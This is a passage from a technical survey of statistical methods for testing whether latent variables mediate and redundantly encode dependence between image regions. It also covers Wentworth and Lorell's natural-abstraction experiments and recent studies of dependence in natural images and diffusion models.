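| No readout | 0.800 | 0.737 |

The remaining 0.159 bits are a false failure, because brightness mediates even though its readout doesn't. A researcher who equated the two would wrongly conclude that the regions share something besides brightness. Rounding a latent, averaging a feature over positions, or reconstructing activations imperfectly with a sparse autoencoder can add this kind of error. A better readout helps diagnose it. Averaging two readouts with independent noise would reduce the remainder to 0.072 bits, whereas dependence from a second shared cause would remain however precise the brightness readout became.

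A standard significance test for a correlation r, calculated from n pairs, uses Fisher's transformation, ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. If the true correlation is zero, the result is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(n − 3). With only 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.444 is 4.7 standard deviations from zero. With 5,400 pairs, the test detects even the correlation of 0.038 in the table's second row about 80% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A generator can easily supply that many pairs, so the amount of information that remains is a more useful measure than its statistical significance.

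### Dependence through shared contrast

Two regions can be uncorrelated and still share information. Suppose each patch contains one edge, and D is the brightness difference across it. The contrast C is 1 or 3 with equal odds and applies to the whole picture, while a separate coin toss in each patch decides which side of the edge is brighter:

D₁ = C × (±1) and D₂ = C × (±1)

The correlation between D₁ and D₂ is exactly zero because their directions are independent. But the size of either difference reveals the contrast, so the patches share 1 bit of information. Fixing C removes that bit. A researcher who relied on correlation would have wrongly concluded that the patches share no information for a latent to explain.

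Shah and Peters use a continuous version of this example to show the opposite error. In their version, the contrast Z and the two local variables it multiplies are independent standard normal variables. Many methods estimate each region's average value given the latent, subtract it, and test whether the residuals are independent. Here the average is zero at every contrast, so subtracting it changes nothing. The residuals still vary in size together, so a sensitive test will report dependence even though the patches are independent given the contrast.

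Shah and Peters add that standard tests of partial correlation can also give wrong results. These tests assume that the variance of the product of the two residuals equals the product of their variances, which is 1 in this example. The actual variance is 3, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would reject a perfect mediator about 26% of the time. Holding the contrast fixed and testing each value separately avoids both problems.

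Kernel measures can detect dependence of any form. A kernel k is a similarity score for two samples, such as the Gaussian kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical patches and close to 0 for very different ones. For n images, the researcher makes one table of similarities between all the left regions and another between all the right regions. Each table is then centred by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is the average product of matching entries in the two centred tables, K̃ and L̃:

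HSIC ≈ (1/n²) Σ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ

The dependence measure is large when pairs of images with similar left regions also tend to have similar right regions. In the edge example, two pictures with the same D₁ have the same D₂ half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for two random pictures.

With a kernel that is 1 for identical values and 0 otherwise, HSIC converges to

Σ [p(x₁, x₂) − p(x₁) p(x₂)]²

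as the sample grows. This is the squared violation of the definition of independence, added up over all combinations. It equals 1/16 in the edge example and falls to zero once the contrast is fixed. With a Gaussian kernel, too, HSIC is zero in the limit only if the regions are independent.

HSIC has no natural unit, and its size depends on the kernel and σ, so it can't replace a measurement in bits. A common choice for σ is based on the median distance between samples. With the raw pixels of a large patch, grain may dominate these distances and make all pairs look about equally similar, so the test would need many more images. Calculating HSIC on a few features of each patch, such as colour and edge strength, reduces this problem. Processing two regions separately can't create dependence between them, so if their features are dependent, the regions are too. Independent features are weaker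 evidence that the regions are independent, because the regions may share something that the features leave out.

### Estimating mutual information from samples

The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE) trains a network f to give high scores to real pairs of regions and low scores to shuffled ones. It relies on the Donsker-Varadhan bound, which holds for any bounded function f:

I(X₁; X₂) ≥ E[f over real pairs] − ln E[e^f over shuffled pairs]

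The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Training raises the right-hand side, and with the best possible f the two sides are equal. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain why estimating the right-hand side from samples is unreliable. Very rare shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the average of e^f. A sample of N pairs can easily contain none of them, which makes the estimate too high.

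"Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information" proves a limit on every method that calculates a lower bound on mutual information from samples, with or without a neural network. Suppose the method's bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. Then, with N ≥ 50 samples, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96% of cases, however much information the variables really share. With a million images, such a method can therefore guarantee at most about 47 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 9 × 10¹³ images.

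Mutual information between discrete variables can't exceed the entropy of either one, so the proof begins with entropy. For a variable with a vast number of possible values, such as the contents of a region, McAllester and Stratos construct a second distribution that keeps the most common values and spreads the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of others. They make that number a multiple of N², large enough that none of these rarer values is likely to occur twice in N samples. Samples from the two distributions then have the same pattern of repeats, so the method can't distinguish them. The second distribution has few enough possible values that its entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. The method has to be correct for this distribution too, so it can't report a higher bound for the first.

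Estimators without a guarantee can do better. McAllester and Stratos write mutual information as a difference of entropies, H(X₁) − H(X₁|X₂), and train one model to predict X₁ without X₂ and another to predict it from X₂. Each model's average log loss estimates one of the entropies. They compared this method with others on pairs of 128-dimensional normal variables with known mutual information. CPC is a contrastive method closely related to the InfoNCE loss that Serez and colleagues used. All values are converted to bits.

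| True mutual information | MINE | CPC | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 13.5 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 49.9 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

The comparison makes every method look better than it would in practice, because McAllester and Stratos tuned the settings using the right answer. The difference of entropies also had an advantage because its models were normal distributions, like the data, but it did almost as well with a logistic distribution. CPC couldn't exceed 7 bits because it compared 128 samples at a time. If two large regions share 150 bits and a latent reduces this to 30, CPC would report about 7 bits both with and without the latent, so the latent would seem to explain nothing.

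The difference of entropies also has a weakness in a mediation test, because its error can be larger than the mutual information being measured. On real text, McAllester and Stratos estimated 120.3 bits between related news articles and −2.4 bits between shuffled ones, although mutual information can't be negative. An error of this size is small next to 120 bits, but it would hide the 0.159 bits in the brightness example. The method gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, because errors in its two models can make the estimate too high or too low.

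Lower bounds also can't establish that a latent mediates. A bound clearly above zero shows that dependence remains, but a bound close to zero could mean either that the regions are independent or that the network failed to find what they share. Researchers can make the second explanation less likely by using several measures and checking that these measures detect dependence deliberately added to the images.

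### When the latent can't be held fixed

For an internal activation, the researcher can observe only one pair of regions for each value of the latent. Shah and Peters prove that if the latent is continuous, no test can solve this problem without further assumptions. Suppose a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which the regions are independent given the latent. It then detects dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are dependent, which is no better than guessing at random.

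The proof hides one region inside the latent. It starts with any distribution in which the regions remain dependent given the latent, and writes the first region and the latent in binary. It cuts off both expansions after a large number of digits, then appends the region's digits to the latent's. This barely changes the latent's value, but the new latent determines the region up to a little noise that can be added separately. The regions are therefore independent given the new latent. Samples from the old and new distributions differ too little for the test to separate them, so a test that detects the dependence in the old one must raise a false alarm in the new one. Considering many ways of hiding the digits extends the argument to tests with complicated rejection rules.

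This resembles using a copy of a region as the latent, except that the copy is hidden in digits too small to notice. Rounding the latent to a fixed number of levels rules out this hidden copy, and the theorem doesn't apply to discrete latents. But rounding also turns the latent into a noisy readout. In the brightness example, rounding S to levels one unit apart leaves a correlation of about 0.25 between the regions, and rounding to levels half a unit apart leaves about 0.08.

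The theorem also doesn't rule out the test with a fixed input. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable when the distribution of one variable given the latent is known. A generator can sample each region from exactly that distribution. For internal activations, every test relies on the assumption that some part of the relationship between the latent and the regions is simple enough to learn.

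Their own proposal, the generalised covariance measure, assumes this only for averages. Two regression models, f and g, predict one number from each region, such as its brightness, given the latent. For each image i, the method multiplies the two prediction errors:

Rᵢ = (x₁ᵢ − f(λᵢ)) (x₂ᵢ − g(λᵢ))

The test statistic is √n times the average of R, divided by the standard deviation of R. If the regions are independent given the latent, the statistic is approximately standard normal, provided the product of the two models' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Dividing by this standard deviation corrects the error in the contrast example. For regions described by many numbers, the researcher calculates the statistic for every pair of numbers, one from each region, and uses the largest.

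The measure detects dependence only when the average covariance given the latent is nonzero. If two brightnesses vary together in some pictures and in opposite directions in others, the positive and negative covariances can cancel.

Duong and Nguyen (2022), in *Conditional Independence Testing via Latent Representation Learning*, remove more than the average. A network learns F(x|λ), the probability that a region's brightness is at most x given the latent. The method replaces each brightness with

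ε = Φ⁻¹( F(x|λ) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If the network has learned F correctly, ε is standard normal for every value of the latent. In the contrast example, this rescales each patch by the picture's contrast, which subtracting an average can't do. The last step tests whether the ε values of the two regions are correlated.

The transformation makes each ε normal on its own, but the ε values are not necessarily jointly normal, so the correlation test can still miss dependence. For example, if brightness is the latent and contrast is the cause left out, the ε values may be uncorrelated but vary in size together. In simulations with 250 to 1,000 samples, the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed dependence were both around 10%, although the nominal false-alarm rate was 5%.

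Their method also handles only one number per region. Duong and Nguyen argue that a test on larger sets of variables can be broken into tests on single pairs, but this is valid only if later tests also condition on the variables already tested. If two pixels in the left region show the two coins from the first section, and a pixel in the right region shows whether they match, then testing one pair of pixels at a time would miss the shared bit, as would taking the largest generalised covariance measure.

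### Tests that learn the conditional distributions

In *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare whole distributions. They train two networks to generate regions from the latent, one for the left region and one for the right. Because the networks use separate noise, their outputs are independent given the latent. If real pairs of regions have the same distribution as these synthetic pairs for every latent value, the latent mediates between the two regions.

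For two images with latents Λ and Λ′, their statistic estimates

E[ U(X₁, X₁′) V(X₂, X₂′) k(Λ, Λ′) ]

The factor U is the kernel similarity of the two left regions, adjusted for what their latents predict:

U = k(X₁, X₁′) − k(X̃₁, X₁′) − k(X₁, X̃₁′) + k(X̃₁, X̃₁′)

Here X̃₁ and X̃₁′ are synthetic left regions generated from Λ and Λ′, and the method averages each term over many of them. V is defined the same way for the right regions. If the latent mediates, knowing U doesn't help predict V once both latents are known, and the expected value of the statistic is zero. The last factor gives more weight to pairs of images with similar latents, which keeps opposite kinds of dependence at different latent values from cancelling out.

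This form is called doubly robust because its expected value remains zero under mediation if either network is correct. If both are slightly wrong, only the product of their errors has to shrink faster than 1/√n, so it is enough for each error to shrink like n^(−0.3). An earlier test, GCIT, uses only one generative adversarial network, whose error has to shrink faster than 1/√n by itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that this rate isn't achievable even in simple linear regression.

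One of their simulations shows how earlier tests can miss dependence. Two variables, each 0 or 1, match in one-third of cases when the latent is 0 and in two-thirds when it is 1. Given the latent, they share 0.082 bits of information, but their covariance averages to zero across the two latent values. With 200 samples and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the new test detected the dependence in 89% of runs. GCIT detected it in 6.6% of runs and DGCIT, a related test with two networks, in 7.2%, both barely above the false-alarm rate. More samples didn't help the older tests. Because this latent takes only two values, a researcher could also avoid the problem by testing for dependence at each value separately.

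In another simulation with 2,000 samples, the false-alarm rate stayed near 5% for latents of up to 200 dimensions, and each test took about three minutes. The test is much more practical than sorting latents into bins, but the two variables in these simulations were single numbers, and learning to generate a detailed region of an image is harder.

Zhang and colleagues applied the test to 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They compressed each image into a code of d numbers and tested whether the image and its digit label were independent given the code. With an autoencoder, the median p-value over 40 batches rose above 5% at d = 7, and the lower quartile did so at d = 10. They take this as evidence that 10 to 15 numbers are enough. With principal components, the median rose above 5% only beyond d = 15.

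This design is close to a test of an internal activation, since a network computes the code from the picture. But each batch contained only 250 pictures, and a p-value above 5% means the test didn't detect dependence at that sample size. With larger batches, the test might have detected dependence in longer codes. A mediation test would also use two regions in place of the picture and label.

More recently, *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) trains a diffusion model for the same purpose, to sample one variable given the conditioning variable. *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of whether two conditional distributions are equal, and reports that existing methods often lose power when the conditioning variable has many dimensions. In an image test, such a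 comparison could check whether a learned network generates regions with the right distribution for each latent value. Without this check, an error in the generated distribution could be mistaken for a failure of mediation.

### Decoding the latent from each region

Redundancy is easier to test because the latent's value is known for every generated image. For each region Xᵢ, the researcher trains a decoder, a network that receives only that region and assigns a probability q to every possible value of the latent. Its average log loss on new images is

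Lᵢ = −E[ log₂ q(Λ|Xᵢ) ]

For a discrete latent, this equals the redundancy error plus a penalty for the decoder's mistakes:

Lᵢ = H(Λ|Xᵢ) + E[ D( P(Λ|Xᵢ) ‖ q(Λ|Xᵢ) ) ]

The penalty is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the decoder's log loss is an upper bound on H(Λ|Xᵢ). A low loss therefore shows that the region nearly determines the latent. A high loss is ambiguous, because a larger or better-trained decoder might lower it. The reverse holds for mediation, where detecting dependence is conclusive but failing to detect it is not.

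Calculating the bound requires the decoder's loss, which accuracy alone doesn't determine. In the first section's noisy camera example, a patch shows the right colour 90% of the time. A decoder that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the colour it sees has a loss of 0.47 bits, which is the true uncertainty. An overconfident decoder that assigns 0.99 makes the same guesses but has a loss of 0.68 bits.

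The researcher has to measure the loss on images that weren't used in training, since a decoder can memorise its training images. The measurement then converges quickly. If the decoder never assigns a probability below 2^(−F), its loss on any image is at most F bits. McAllester and Stratos use a standard result to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average over N images is within

F √[ ln(2/δ) / (2N) ]

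of the true loss. With a maximum loss of 10 bits and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.14 bits for 10,000 images and 0.014 bits for a million. The number of images doesn't have to grow exponentially with the information, as it does for a guaranteed lower bound.

The researcher should also compare the loss with the latent's entropy. For a feature that is active in only 1% of images, a loss of 0.1 bits is worse than always predicting a probability of 1%, which would give a loss equal to the feature's entropy, 0.08 bits. If a latent has several parts, the decoder can predict each part separately. The sum of the losses is still an upper bound, but it may be too high if the parts are correlated, because each prediction ignores the other parts.

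When the latent is continuous, log loss does not measure uncertainty on an absolute scale, because the decoder assigns probability densities, whose values depend on the latent's units. The entropy of a density can also be negative. Rounding the latent to discrete values restores ordinary entropy, but the result depends on how finely the researcher rounds.

In the brightness example, rounding S to levels 0.25 apart gives it about 4.05 bits of entropy, of which about 2.9 remain once one region is known. With levels 0.1 apart, about 4.2 of 5.4 bits remain. The finer levels make the redundancy error much larger, although the region provides about 1.15 bits of information in both cases. A researcher therefore has to choose the levels in advance and report them with the result.

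Another option is the stochastic redundancy error, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), which doesn't depend on the units or on rounding. The researcher trains one decoder on the left region and another on both regions, then subtracts the second loss from the first. In the brightness example, seeing the second region reduces the variance of the true brightness S from 0.2 to 0.111, which gives an error of ½ log₂(1.8) = 0.42 bits. No exact mediator can have a smaller error at a correlation of 0.8. However, the difference between two decoder losses is no longer an upper bound. If the decoder that sees both regions is poorly trained, the latent will look more redundant than it is.

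## What the framework's authors tried, from 2021 to 2025

Wentworth, Lorell and their collaborators tried several times to compute natural abstractions, first in a simulated network simple enough to solve exactly and later in image generators. Wentworth published figures for the first attempt but only short verbal reports on the others.

### Linear networks in 2021

In spring 2021 Wentworth simulated a network of 50,000 variables spread over a plane. Each variable was a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus normally distributed noise of its own. He had in mind a solid object whose small chunks push on each other elastically while heat jostles them. He linked the variables with a Delaunay triangulation, which joins scattered points into triangles with mostly short sides, so most pairs were many links apart.

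He then picked two distant groups of variables, X and Y, and calculated how many numbers computed from X would capture everything it reveals about Y. If all the variables have a mean of zero, the best prediction of Y is

E[Y|X] = Cov(Y, X) Cov(X, X)⁻¹ X

The spread of Y around this prediction is the same for every value of X. The number of weighted sums of X that matter for Y is therefore the number of nonzero singular values of the covariance matrix between the two groups. For groups of 109 and 129 variables, Wentworth found at most seven such values. He thought only three were truly nonzero and attributed the others to rounding error, because they were at most about a hundred-millionth the size of the largest.

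Next he kept the first group and replaced the second with another distant one. The summary again had about three variables, and at most eight. Two of the three patterns of weights were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. The hypothesis predicts this, since the same few facts about a place should matter to many distant places.

A group's boundary variables screen off its interior from the rest of the network, so a short summary would be unsurprising if it only listed those variables. To test whether it did, Wentworth enlarged a group step by step. The number of boundary variables grew, while the number of summary variables stayed flat.

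The result depends partly on the weights and the layout. With small weights, noise erases all information over a distance, and with large ones a single pattern dominates the whole network. Both make the summary short for uninteresting reasons, so Wentworth set the weights near the boundary between the two cases. When he linked variables at random instead of by position, even distant ones were only a few steps apart. The summaries then grew to 10 or 12 variables and didn't always match from one distant group to the next. Photographs probably fall between the two layouts, because neighbouring parts of a scene affect each other but the sun lights the whole scene.

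Counting singular values also doesn't measure information, because their size depends on the variables' units. Suppose two distant variables each have a variance of 10,000 and their covariance is 5,000, and another two each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.99. The singular values are 5,000 and 0.99, yet the first pair shares 0.21 bits and the second 2.8 bits. In Wentworth's network, the noise on every variable probably prevents tiny covariances from carrying much information, but confirming that would require computing correlations rather than covariances.

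Wentworth made this calculation before he had the conditions for a natural latent, and it tests only part of them. A complete summary of X contains all the information in X about Y, so it automatically mediates between X and Y. The only finding is therefore that the summary is small. The calculation does not test redundancy, which would require that the summary could also be recovered from Y.

Wentworth told a reader that he had first run the simulation two or three weeks earlier, before he published the post announcing the project, and that he had strongly expected it to work since the previous December. He therefore already had one favourable result when he announced the test.

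Another reader wondered whether the principal components of one group, calculated without using any distant group, would give the same summary. Wentworth agreed that they roughly should if the group is large enough to contain several distant chunks. In a small group, the largest components could describe internal behaviour that has no effect elsewhere. GANSpace's ranking of directions has the same weakness.

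One objection in the same discussion concerned designed systems. Engineers often keep noise low and remove redundancy in these systems, and many parts may be adjusted to hold one quantity steady. Wentworth expected a quantity someone is trying to control to leave traces in many places, which would make it a natural abstraction, but he hadn't worked out the mathematics. The objection matters for photographs because many of the things in them, including bicycles, are designed.

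### Why the linear method did not extend

Wentworth had hoped to handle more complicated systems by treating them as approximately linear within small regions. In his six-month review in September 2021, he reported that chaos had ended this plan sooner than he expected. The state of a chaotic system leaves any small region, travels a long way and eventually comes back arbitrarily close to where it started. A linear approximation describes only what happens inside the region, so it can't show which information is lost before the state returns.

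He went back to theory, and his main result was the Telephone Theorem. Part of its appeal was practical. A full probability table for ten patches of wood in a chair, each with 100 possible states, would need 10²⁰ entries, but a constraint of the form f(X) = g(Y) needs only the two functions. A researcher can look for these by solving equations instead of integrating over every source of noise.

One reader replied that many useful systems aren't chaotic, and that linear systems with feedback would have been a sensible intermediate step. Wentworth answered that the theorem covers far more than chaos. This is true, but the experiments still lacked a case between the linear network and much harder systems.

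A second reader worried that someone who designs both the simulated world and the method for finding abstractions in it may only recover his own assumptions. Wentworth compared information at a distance to the conservation of energy, which holds no matter who writes the equations. The comparison is fair for a real gas, but Wentworth had chosen the layout and weights of the 2021 network himself. A generator trained on photographs reduces this problem because nobody specified what distant parts of the photographs have in common.

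### The Game of Life and a generator of digits

Wentworth had hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022. In his review that December, he reported two attempts in one line each. He and Jeffery Andrade had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, which "basically did not work". Wentworth had also tried to calculate "local" natural abstractions in a generative image network, which he said worked quite well, though he did not explain what he meant by "local".

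The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and all other cells die or stay dead. These rules produce recognisable objects such as the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. The game is an attractive test because anyone can see whether an algorithm has picked out the gliders.

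The Game of Life may also be an unusually hard case for this theory. A glider passes through a fixed patch of the grid and leaves no record there, so a method that compares fixed regions could easily miss it. The algorithm may have failed for other reasons, such as needing too much computation. Without a description of the method or any figures, the failure is very weak evidence against the hypothesis.

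The success is equally hard to interpret. Two years later Jenner, one of the three critics who reviewed the programme in 2023, asked whether it came from a different kind of experiment than the more recent ones. Wentworth replied that he had used a small network trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits.

MNIST images are only 28 pixels wide, and the digit sits within the central 20, so information has little room to travel. The corners are nearly always blank. The two halves of an 8 belong to one continuous line, so they could depend on each other through the pixels in between, without a summary that survives over a distance. If "local" meant small changes around one image, as in the Jacobian method, the experiment also left open whether a variable keeps the same meaning from one digit to the next.

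### The image editor

By the end of 2023 Wentworth thought natural latents had basically solved his main mathematical problem, how to handle approximation. He and Lorell spent the next three to four months building an image editor. They took a standard image generator and tried to edit natural latents among its internal variables. If the natural latents matched human concepts better than other internal variables did, users would feel that they were changing the things in the picture directly, and their reactions would help improve the theory.

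Wentworth and Lorell deliberately chose the easiest and roughest method at every step. They thought it probably wouldn't work but might, and that they would at least learn something if it failed. The editor did not work very well. Wentworth was more disappointed by the lack of useful feedback, and the two came to see the project as a major mistake.

Wentworth replied to Jenner that the editor had worked about as well as the MNIST experiment had, and that the standard had risen. He had been satisfied with the digits if anything moved in a natural way, but he and Lorell wanted to use the editor to do things like move one person's head.

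That goal is demanding for the theory as well as the software. A patch on someone's knee reveals little about exactly where their head is, so the head's position fails the redundancy condition over regions spread across the whole picture. It might still be a natural latent over parts of the head, because the left eye and the chin each show roughly where the head is. But those parts move with the head, so a researcher would have to locate the head in every image before defining the regions. *The Plan* suggests the related approach of looking for components of a large summary that are natural over particular chunks of a system, such as the separate wires and transistors of a circuit.

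The editor's makers learned little from it because an edit could look wrong for any of three reasons. The generator might have no natural latent for that part of the picture, the search might have settled on the wrong variable, or the variable might be right and the edit faulty. Measuring mediation and redundancy before editing would have shown whether the problem was the variable or the edit.

Wentworth reported no such measurements for the digits or the editor. His verdicts, "quite well" in one case and not very well in the other, describe how the results looked to him and Lorell. A generator could satisfy both conditions almost perfectly and still be awkward to edit. The earlier success and the editor's failure are therefore both weak evidence about whether the hypothesis is true.

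Later in 2024 Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. To simulate a fluid at several scales, a person usually has to choose which summary statistics to track at each scale, and they hoped to use the theory to automate this choice. The work had produced nothing notable by the end of the year. By then they had begun another project, this one with an image generator, and Wentworth said they might write about it.

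In 2022 Wentworth wrote that when theory advances faster than expected and practice advances more slowly than expected, the theory may be losing touch with reality, although the difference was still too small to worry him. Jenner, who quoted the remark in 2024, suspected that much of the difficulty would lie in getting good results with deep learning, and that more theory in other settings would do little to help.

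Wentworth answered that putting the theory into practice had been about as hard as he expected. He worried more that findings about today's networks wouldn't apply to later ones. In 2021 he had privately estimated that the whole plan would take about eight years, including five to get from theory to practice, so a slow start fit that forecast. But a forecast that allows for years without practical success is hard to check along the way, and the measurements are still missing.

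### Images or text as test material

At the end of 2024 Wentworth also defended choosing image generators over language models. He thought interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, were making a mistake by concentrating on language. Their most advanced idea was to look for sparse features, which in his view capture one common kind of pattern in the world but probably far from all of them.

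Wentworth wants to know which patterns in the physical world a network represents, and he argues that it is much easier to get from pixels to that world than from words. If a researcher finds a statistical relationship between the words "human" and "dog" inside a language model, working out what it implies about actual people and dogs takes a complicated further argument. If an image generator learned from photographs, a relationship between the human and dog parts of its images is more direct, because it might show where dogs tend to stand in relation to people. To find that relationship, the researcher would also have had to understand the lower-level patterns that make up a dog in a picture, which Wentworth considers valuable in itself.

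An interpretability researcher replied that the choice between text and images makes little difference to most questions the field can currently ask, such as when networks divide into modules and how they correct errors in their own activations. The researcher argued that internet text and images are both closely tied to the structure of the world, so answers from one should mostly apply to the other. But the researcher accepted that images were better suited to studying how patterns like dogs arise from lower-level ones, which is the question that matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

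Another objection was that images are messy. A photograph is a grid of coloured pixels that shows a three-dimensional scene from one angle and in one light, whereas the word "chair" is already close to the concept that people use. But that is a strong reason to avoid text when testing this hypothesis. A network that reads the word "chair" receives the abstraction from people, so finding it inside the network is weak evidence that the physical world favours it.

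Pixels have a related drawback, because distance in a picture can differ greatly from physical distance. A lamp post and a mountain kilometres away from it can occupy neighbouring pixels, and the two ends of a train can lie at opposite edges of the frame. The distance between regions that an image test uses is therefore only a rough substitute for physical separation.

Readers also discussed model size. One had heard from people in the field that many methods work better on larger and more capable language models, presumably because their representations have more structure. Another weakly expected larger models to be harder to interpret. A third suggested trying Wentworth and Lorell's ideas on image models far larger than necessary, since scale sometimes makes things less muddled, though this might be too expensive.

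Even small image networks can be hard to understand. In *Can dictionary learning uncover sparse features in an MNIST model?*, Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues describe how their interpretability team at Anthropic began with very simple networks that classify MNIST digits, expecting them to be easier to understand than language models. Such a network is fairly easy to analyse when it has no hidden layer, because each pixel counts for or against each digit. But they know of no account of how the network works once it has even one hidden layer.

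Their networks classify digits rather than generate them, but the difficulty would probably affect anyone searching a small generator for a meaningful variable. It matters less for measuring dependence, because a researcher with a candidate latent can sample images and compare regions without knowing how the network computes them.

### The change of focus in 2025

*The Plan* reports that Wentworth and Lorell still published some work on natural latents in 2025, but that their main focus had moved elsewhere. It gives no result from the generator project under way a year earlier. Wentworth now divides the work into a "territory-first" approach, which looks for properties of physical systems that favour particular abstractions, and a "mind-first" approach, which looks for general laws about how trained networks represent their data.

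The first approach had taken up most of Wentworth and Lorell's effort in previous years, and it still has large gaps. Natural latents may identify the variables that belong in a high-level law, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, without giving the law that relates them. They also summarise what is relevant far away, but don't show how to fill in the fine detail of a small region. That would first require sampling a realistic boundary for the region, and Wentworth and Lorell don't know how to do this either. A trained image generator can produce plausible detail throughout a picture, which makes it useful for experiments, but its weights don't provide the general rule the two researchers want.

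Wentworth describes the mind-first approach as much less developed and says they are actively working on it. He wants to find out how networks represent the structure of their data without having to know that structure in advance. The image editor instead started from a mathematical definition of a latent and searched a network for variables that fit it. If the mind-first approach succeeds, researchers could examine networks trained on images or video and use what they find to improve the definition.

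## How far dependence reaches in natural images and diffusion models

Researchers outside Wentworth's programme have measured the dependence between distant parts of images, mostly to explain how diffusion models produce new images. Their results are relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but many concern a different kind of independence from the one the hypothesis predicts.

### A ring of pixels or a few numbers

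Let A be a small patch of an image, B a ring of pixels around it, and C the rest of the image. One claim is that the patch is independent of the far pixels given the ring:

I(A; C | B) = 0

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts instead that a short list of numbers Λ makes them nearly independent:

I(A; C | Λ) ≈ 0

A ring three pixels wide around a single pixel already contains 48 pixels, and every patch has a different ring, so a ring does not summarize the whole image.

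Neither claim implies the other. Suppose an image has 256 rows, and a separate coin toss makes each row entirely red or entirely blue. A ring one pixel wide around the patch shows the colour of every row that passes through it, so the first claim holds exactly. But the left and right edges of the image share 256 bits, and no short list can account for them.

A noisy picture of a single colour shows the reverse. Suppose a picture of 28 by 28 pixels is red or blue with equal probability, and each pixel independently has some chance of showing the wrong colour. Given the true colour, which is a single bit, all the pixels are independent at any level of noise. The table shows how much information the centre pixel still shares with the far pixels once its eight neighbours are known.

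| Chance that a pixel shows the wrong colour | Bits still shared, given the eight neighbours | Bits still shared, given the true colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.024 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.040 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.022 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

With little noise, the eight neighbours are enough to determine the colour, and the far pixels add nothing. With moderate noise, the neighbours leave some doubt about the colour, and the other 775 pixels remove it. At 50% noise, the pixels carry no information. The eight neighbours are therefore the worst substitute for the full set of pixels at intermediate noise, and experiments with diffusion models have found the same pattern.

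### Shared variance in photographs

The Gaussian scale mixture is the classical precedent for a small latent that explains dependence in photographs. It describes the responses of filters that each measure contrast at one position, orientation and scale. Neighbouring responses can be uncorrelated and still tend to be large in magnitude in the same places, such as foliage, and small in others, such as clear sky.

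Wainwright and Simoncelli modelled this pattern in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, which they presented in 1999. They wrote two neighbouring responses as

x₁ = √z · u₁ and x₂ = √z · u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are jointly normal and z is a hidden positive number that sets the variance of both. This number plays the same role as the contrast in the earlier example of two edges. If u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated, the responses are independent once z is fixed.

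Wainwright and Simoncelli estimated z from nearby responses and divided each response by the square root of z. The rescaled responses were close to normally distributed, and most of the dependence between neighbours disappeared. This supports the idea that a single number, z, mediates the dependence between neighbours in real photographs.

Redundancy depends on the size of the regions, because a single response gives a poor estimate of z, while 50 independent responses estimate it to within about 20%. The model is limited as evidence mainly because each z applies to only one neighbourhood. A photograph with both sky and foliage needs many values of z, and the model's success within neighbourhoods does not show whether a few variables could account for what distant neighbourhoods share.

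### A theory of local denoising

Diffusion models raise the question of distance in another way, because the network must predict each clean pixel from a noisy image. If its training set is finite, the prediction with the lowest average error is a weighted average of the training images. Leaving out a rescaling of the image, the weight of training image xᵢ, given the noisy image y, is

wᵢ ∝ exp( −‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ² )

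where σ² is the variance of the noise. As the noise decreases, the closest training image gets almost all the weight, so a model that followed this rule could only reproduce its training images.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, change the rule in two ways. For each pixel, they compare only the small patch around it with patches of the training images. They also let the matching patch come from any position, because a convolutional network treats all positions alike except near the border. The result is a mosaic in which neighbouring patches fit together but distant ones can come from different training images.

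Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the rule can produce any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch, such as one with a black left half and a white right half. In the training set, one bit determines every pixel and can be recovered from any one of them, so it is an exact natural latent. The local rule does not preserve this latent, so a mediation test on such a generator would find less shared information than the training images contain.

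The rule needs one measurement from the trained network, the patch size at each stage of generation, which starts large and shrinks to less than about 5 pixels near the end. Using these patch sizes, Kamb and Ganguli compared the rule's output with the network's output from the same starting noise. They measured the match with r², which is 1 when two images are identical. Across several small image collections and two convolutional designs, the best version of the rule had a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the abstract gives 0.95 but the detailed results give 0.90.

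The agreement includes the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs, and the rule produced the same defect from the same noise. Near the end of generation, the pixels of one leg do not directly affect those of another, so nothing corrects the number of legs.

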